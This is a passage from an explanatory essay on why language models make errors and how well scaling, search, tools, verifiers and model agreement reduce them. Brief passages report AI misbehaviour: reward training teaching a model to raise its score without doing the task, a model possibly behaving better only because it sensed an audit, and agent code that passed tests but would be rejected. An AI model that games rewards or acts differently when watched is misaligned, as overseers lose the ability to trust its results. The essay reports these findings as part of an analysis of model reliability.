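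The proof is correct, but it applies only to models that must answer every question. A program asked whether another program will stop could run it for a million steps, then answer "yes" if it has stopped and "I don't know" if it has not, and it would never be wrong. Infinitely many errors can also be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1 in 1,000 of the first million whole numbers is a square. Programmers often need to know whether a particular loop will end, and in many cases the answer is easy to prove.

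The argument from finite size compares the number of possible models with the number of possible sets of answers. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit questions, so a list of arbitrary yes-or-no answers to all of them takes about 1.1 trillion bits. A model with 16 gigabytes of parameters, or 128 billion bits, cannot reproduce most such lists. But a model ten times larger has enough bits, so the argument sets a limit for each model size, not one limit that holds for every size. Nearly all of these lists are also random, and nobody needs a model to reproduce them.

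A model cannot infer an arbitrary fact, one with no pattern behind it, so somebody has to put that fact in the training data or the prompt. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that learning such facts takes an impossible amount of data, but their proof treats a formula for how many examples are enough as a formula for how many are necessary. For a million yes-or-no facts, with the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure both set at 1 percent, the main terms of the formula come to about 184 billion examples. A million examples are enough if they state each fact once, without mistakes.

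Together these theorems rule out a model that answers every possible question, never declines and is never wrong. Most people need much less. A pharmacist who uses a model to check doses against a reference book needs to know how often it misreads the book, and whether it declines when the book has no answer. The theorems set no minimum error rate for such a task.

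## How far larger models reduce the remaining errors

Only measurement can show how much a larger model helps with everyday tasks such as the pharmacist's. Developers have thoroughly measured how much better larger models predict text, and a simple formula describes the improvement. It is harder to say how many mistakes this improvement removes.

### What the scaling law predicts

The formula is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the DeepMind model mentioned earlier:

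L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses. A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and B/D^β the part that comes from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Majumdar identifies E with the entropy of the output given the input. For example, if a writer could equally well have put "big" or "large", no model can reliably predict which word comes next.

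The DeepMind team's 2022 estimates were 0.34 for α, 0.28 for β and 2.44 bits per token for E. Their formula gives these losses for Chinchilla itself, in the first row, and for some imaginary variants:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.79 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.73 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 2.67 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 2.68 |
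| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 2.62 |

Training on ten times as much text lowers the loss nearly as much as an unlimited number of parameters would. A larger model learns more from the same text, but with the same training method its loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

Majumdar derives a stricter version, in which only the larger of the two middle terms counts. In this version, adding parameters brings no improvement when text is the scarcer resource. The original formula is a special case that applies when developers increase parameters and text in balance.

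### Ten billion times the resources

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that larger models will never be reliable enough for most scientific work. They use an older scaling law, which an OpenAI team published in 2020. It has no floor E, and they treat the loss as if it were the model's error:

error = (N/N₀)^(−α)

N is the amount of some resource, and N₀ is a constant. The exponent α was 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. Coveney and Succi generously round α up to 0.1. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10^(1/0.1) = 10¹⁰ times as much of the resource. They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many random samples and has an exponent of 0.5.

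| Exponent | Resources needed to halve the error | Resources needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Monte Carlo) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 (the generous figure) | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| 0.075 (parameters) | About 10,000 times | 2 × 10¹³ times |
| 0.05 (computation) | About a million times | 10²⁰ times |

The arithmetic is correct. The error keeps falling, but the "wall" is the point where reducing it further would take more resources than anyone could provide.

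Coveney and Succi suggest two reasons for such low exponents. Networks learn by turning inputs in which extreme values are rare into outputs in which they are common, and averages of such outputs converge slowly. Large datasets also contain many accidental correlations, whose number grows with the size of the dataset. Both reasons are plausible, but they do not measure how much either contributes.

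Leaving out the floor, E, makes a large difference. Under the DeepMind estimates, no amount of scaling could cut the total loss to a tenth, because E accounts for most of it. The part above E falls much faster than Coveney and Succi's exponents suggest. Cutting that part to a tenth takes about 870 times the parameters and 3,700 times the text, or roughly three million times the computation. This is far less than 10²⁰ times, but still far too expensive. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that nobody will remove most of a model's avoidable loss by size alone.

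### Why loss is a poor measure of error

Coveney and Succi acknowledge that equating loss with error is "not entirely correct". An approximation error of zero means a perfect result, but driving a language model's loss too low can make its answers worse. They also note that mispredicting a word often does no harm, especially midway through a chain of reasoning that the model can still revise. In their view, this no longer holds once a model has to do exact scientific work.

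A small drop in loss can also come with a large drop in errors. Suppose a 1,000-token medical report contains one token that matters, the word "positive" or "negative". If a better model raises the probability of the right word from 50 to 99 percent, the share of wrong reports falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.001 bits per token, which few people would notice on a chart. Another model might lower its loss much more by learning which synonyms the doctor prefers, without getting any more diagnoses right.

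Figures from OpenAI's models show how loosely the two are connected. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the loss of four base models, together with the scores of the finished models on an index that merges many tests of ability into one scale:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
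| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 better mainly through reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 relied on size instead. Coveney and Succi cite it as an example of diminishing returns, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says many people found its release disappointing. GPT-4.5 still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so the extra size helped, but o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss.

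Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, on the company's own test data, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Ivanov measured this effect across downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, the capability score rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models. The uncertainty is wide, from 35 to 75 percent, but a large part of recent progress clearly did not come from lower loss.

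Coveney and Succi's calculation covers one way to reduce errors, and developers have others. They acknowledge this limit in their paper, which considers only plain language models and excludes those trained to reason.

### Small gains over long tasks

A small reduction in errors per step can also make a model much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right completes the task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

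| Errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |

The model in the last row can handle tasks ten times as long as the model in the first row can. On a test of single steps, however, they would score 99.9 and 99, and a reader who saw only those scores might conclude that progress had stalled.

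*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the knowledge and the plan that a long task required, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even when the smaller ones made no mistakes when tested on a single step. But once a model's earlier errors were in the text in front of it, it became more likely to make new ones. Greater size did not prevent this, but letting the model reason before each step did.

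Because errors compound over the steps of a task, halving the errors per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. But if making the model larger were the only way to halve them, and the exponent were 0.1, this would still take 1,024 times the resources.

Checking for errors along the way can take far fewer resources than using a larger model. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes as they happen and the model corrects them, errors fall from 1 percent per step to 0.1 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Achieving the same with a larger model would take ten billion times the resources, according to Coveney and Succi's formula. Majumdar proves that occasional intervention by a perfect verifier can limit the errors that build up in a long output. Without a verifier, errors build up most in open-ended writing, where each part depends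 on many distant parts, while Majumdar's theory puts an upper limit on them in code, where most dependencies are short.

### What caused the fall in loss in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. Cotra and Denain estimate that it fell about seven times as fast as before, or between four and ten times depending on how one draws the trend lines. This suggests that size is not the only way to lower loss, because progress should otherwise have slowed as models became more expensive.

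OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761 and a typical probability of 47 percent. Despite this seemingly modest change, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

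How much of this came from size is hard to determine. With unchanged methods and the exponent of 0.05 for computation, going from 0.904 to 0.761 would take

(0.904/0.761)^(1/0.05) ≈ 31

times as much computation. OpenAI could plausibly have increased its computation that much in two and a half years. But better methods could also account for the whole change. The company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading downloadable model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. When Magic then used ten times as much computation with the same methods, its loss on code fell by only 4 percent, from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte.

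Better methods also seem to help explain Anthropic's progress. As at OpenAI, its loss has fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, says that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in what models can do.

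"Better methods" includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the best public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text reduced the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and improvements in the models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful filtering, because they have room for more text of mixed quality. They add that many model improvements helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

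The gains therefore can't be divided neatly between better methods and larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements lowered the loss more when developers used more computation. If a new method saves no computation in a small model and a great deal in a large one, the gain depends on both the method and the model's size.

The recent pace may not last either. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commentator argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its base models for two years, then put two years of research into one model in about March 2026 and caught up on computation soon afterwards. If so, the steep fall partly comes from a backlog of delayed improvements. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years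 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

Techkoll reports that two indexes of model capability show no similar acceleration in 2026. Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through problems. OpenAI's models got much better at this before 2026, while their loss barely changed.

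### Larger models and the willingness to answer

A model can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers if it stops declining questions it cannot answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues compared earlier and later models from several families. The earlier models often avoided questions, while the later ones, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, much more often gave answers that looked sensible but were wrong. People checking the answers often missed these errors on difficult questions.

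Those models are now old, and the study could not isolate the effect of size because the later models were also trained differently. More recent evidence suggests that training matters a great deal. The two small OpenAI models compared earlier had nearly the same accuracy, but o4-mini gave far more wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini because it hardly ever declined to answer.

Larger models may also be more reliable in some ways. Anthropic put four models through the later stages of training at about the same time, then used an automated audit to score their misbehaviour, with lower scores being better. According to 机器之心, the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better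 just for the audit. The scores measure misbehaviour in general, not how often the models get facts wrong.

Kaplan's explanation is that a stronger base model learns the intended lesson from later training more easily. Anthropic's reward training uses thousands of different tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. A developer who saves money by using more reward training instead of a larger base model may therefore replace some errors with others.

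### Size compared with other remedies

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, allows a direct comparison between a larger model and a search engine. OpenAI published these results in early 2025:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, a much larger model | 63% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, with web search | 88% |

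Size helped considerably, since a larger model can store more facts. Search helped much more and nearly eliminated the difference between the small model and the larger one. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of search because the test uses questions whose answers are on the web. Search cannot find a birthday that nobody has published, and it can return a page that is wrong.

For calculation, a tool is usually better than a larger model. If a model adds a column of 1,000 numbers one at a time, with a 99.9 percent chance of getting each addition right, it will reach the correct total only about 37 percent of the time. If it writes a one-line program instead, it needs to get only that line right, because the computer does the additions.

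Tools and repeated attempts also seem to explain some of the progress attributed to the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around when reasoning models appeared, but one of its measures, based on the WeirdML test, showed no such change. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reward training has not prepared models for these limits.

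Repeated sampling can reduce errors without outside information. Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This is an easy way to avoid errors, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, and it misses any mistake the model makes both times.

An independent verifier can catch those mistakes, and it is the only one of these remedies that can, in the best case, remove nearly all errors. Its own error rate limits how many it can remove, as the calculations about false acceptance showed. That rate can be practically zero for a mathematical proof, but no verifier that reliable exists for an essay or a business plan.

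These remedies work best with a good model. A better model writes better search queries, uses a calculator when it needs one and produces fewer wrong answers for the verifier to catch.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

People who lack a verifier often ask several models the same question and trust the answer if the models agree. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

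Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2 percent of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8 percent. So when all three agree, they are right about 98 percent of the time.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a falsehood that is widespread in every model's training data. All three models then give the same wrong answer to 10 percent of the questions and make independent errors on the rest. Each is still wrong 20 percent of the time, but when all three agree, they are right only 86 percent of the time. Even a majority vote of a thousand such models would be wrong on the 10 percent of questions affected by the falsehood.

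Real models share habits and mistakes. Coveney and Succi report that when asked for a random number between 1 and 50, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answered 27, while xAI's Grok answered 42 first and then 27. Any number in that range was an acceptable answer, but independent models would hardly ever have agreed on one. The eight models that Iyengar used as judges also shared many mistakes, as described earlier.

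Different models probably make many of the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same web text, use similar designs, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. Larger models may share a greater proportion of their mistakes. As a model grows, it makes fewer mistakes due to its own limited capacity, and those that remain are more likely to come from data that other models share. Similarly, among the chess models trained on human games, stronger players made more similar moves and pooling them helped less.

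Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement. If two models give different dates for a treaty, at least one is wrong and the user knows to look it up. If they give the same date, both may have learned it from the same mistaken page. Checking the date against the treaty's text is a better test than asking ten more models, because the text does not depend on what the models learned.

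### When a larger model is enough

Using a larger model is a sensible way to reduce errors when the training data covers the subject many times, the task is short and the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. Examples are explaining photosynthesis, translating a friendly letter and suggesting titles for a talk. Larger models avoid some of the mistakes that smaller ones make on these tasks, and any that remain do little damage.

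Making a model larger does little to fix errors about facts that are rare, recent or private. To answer a question about yesterday's court ruling or a customer's order, a model of any size needs to be given the ruling or the order.

Long or repeated tasks need a check even if the model is very good. If a company uses a model to prepare 10,000 payslips and 99.9 percent are correct, it will send out about ten wrong ones. A model with a tenth as many errors would reduce that to about one, but nobody would know which payslip was wrong. A payroll program that recalculates every payslip from the contracts and hours would find all the arithmetic errors from either model, but it would not find errors in the contracts themselves.

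The check also has to cover what the user wants. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. The code did what the tests checked for, but a maintainer still had to decide whether it belonged in the project.
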